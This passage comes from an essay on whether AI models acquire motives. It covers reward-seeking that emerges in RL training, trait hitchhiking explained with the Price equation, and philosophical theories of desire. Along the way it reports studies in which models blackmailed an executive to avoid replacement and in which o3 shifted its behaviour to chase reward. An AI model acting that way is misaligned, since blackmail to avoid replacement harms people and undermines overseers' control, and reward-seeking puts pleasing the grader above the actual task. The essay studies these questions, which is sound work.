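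The effect isn't universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, and it isn't clear why, because the two models differ in many ways. But evidently a model can go through this kind of training without becoming noticeably more inclined to please its grader, which makes it less likely that the goal is simply part of becoming more capable.

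### How training spreads a motive

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It breaks down a change in a trait into the training pressures behind it. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

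Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model makes 10,000 successful attempts during training. If they are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, training can strengthen a special trick for each kind 1,000 times. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it can strengthen each trick only ten times. But asking "what will the grader reward?" could help with all 10,000 attempts in either case. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

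A trait can also spread without helping at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change under natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with success / average success

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem, and 40 begin with the word "Okay". Of those 40, 30 are correct, and so are 30 of the other 60, so the average success is 0.6. The covariance is the share of attempts that have both the word and the right answer, minus the share we would expect if the two were unrelated: 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06. Dividing by 0.6 gives 0.1, so the word's frequency should rise from 40% to 50%. Keeping only the 60 correct attempts gives the same result, since 30 of them begin with "Okay". Real training shifts the odds more gradually. The frequency can rise even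 if the word never helped, because it may just tend to appear when the model is reasoning carefully.

In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that a trait that played no part in the reward spread when it was correlated with good answers and declined when the correlation was negative. If no attempt showed the trait, it could not spread, however useful it might have been.

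A motive could spread through a model in the same way. If very able models turned out to share a motive, it might be because the motive helps or came along with something else that does. Either way, the motive could be a by-product of how the models became able rather than part of their ability, as Pinker says of the human wish to beat rivals.

### Borrowed motives and felt ones

A goal that training has produced is different from a motive that a model imitates. Language models learn from text by people who wanted love, money, revenge or a quiet life, and can write convincingly as any of them. The same model can write as a ruthless banker and, a minute later, as a monk if a user asks it to. A commenter on Daily Nous points out that a chatbot can print a plea for freedom just because its words follow the pattern of such pleas.

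Imitation can still affect what an agent does. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, *Agentic Misalignment*, models from several companies managed email at fictional firms, and many of them blackmailed an executive who was about to have them replaced. They may have been playing the part of a threatened machine from fiction, or reasoning that they couldn't finish their work if someone shut them down. Neither explanation requires fear, but they imply different behavior. An agent that only wanted to finish its work should stop resisting if it learned that its replacement would finish the work just as well, while one playing a part might keep resisting.

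Whether any of this counts as desire depends on the theory of desire. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss several in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). On one theory, to want something is to be disposed to do what you believe will bring it about. On another, it is to have an inner representation of the thing that guides action in the right way. On a third, a being has whatever desires best explain its behaviour.

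Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents meet the conditions of many such theories. Their example is an experiment with a simulated town, where each inhabitant was a language model connected to a written memory and a plan for the day. The researchers gave one inhabitant, a café owner, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited others, they passed the news on, and several turned up at the right time. It's natural to explain this by saying that the café owner wanted to hold a party and believed that people would come if invited.

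The researchers had typed in the desire, and they could easily have replaced it with a wish to close the café. But people also get some of their desires from others, and someone who loses a desire easily may still have had it. A harder problem is that some philosophers think a real desire involves feeling, such as pleasure at the thought of the party or disappointment if nobody comes. On that view, the café owner had a desire only if it was sentient, and nothing it did at the party shows that it was.

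It also isn't obvious *what* would have the desire. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent, since one model may be holding separate conversations with thousands of users. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have an answer for agents like the café owner, which have their own memory and plans. A plain chat model has neither outside the conversation, so at most it has a goal while it is answering. Kirk-Giannini nevertheless wrote in the same discussion that language models had already reached human-level intelligence more than two years earlier.

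### The model and the professor

A chat model resembles the professor who lost his drive and sat in silence until his neurologist asked him a question. Both answer sensibly when asked, but neither starts a conversation. If the professor was still intelligent, waiting to be asked is not enough to show that a chat model lacks intelligence.

The likeness between the professor and a chat model is limited. While he sat in his chair, he was awake, his body needed food, and he could later report that he had been thinking of nothing. Between prompts, a chat model does no computation for that conversation. The professor's inactivity also resulted from something that had happened to him, whereas a chat model waits because its developers intended it to.

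Patients like him also need someone to keep urging them on, whereas OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. In the hand-grip experiment, such patients reacted to the money but didn't act on it. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour drastically depending on what it predicted would earn a reward, but nobody knows whether any reaction accompanied the change.

The most important difference between the professor and a language model is how they acquired their abilities. The professor learned before he lost his drive. A language model comes closer to a being that learned without ever having any drive, because it doesn't need to be hungry, lonely or ambitious to learn from text. But people with such motives wrote the text and chose many of the problems the model practised on, so it may have depended on human motives to learn, even if it didn't need to have them itself.
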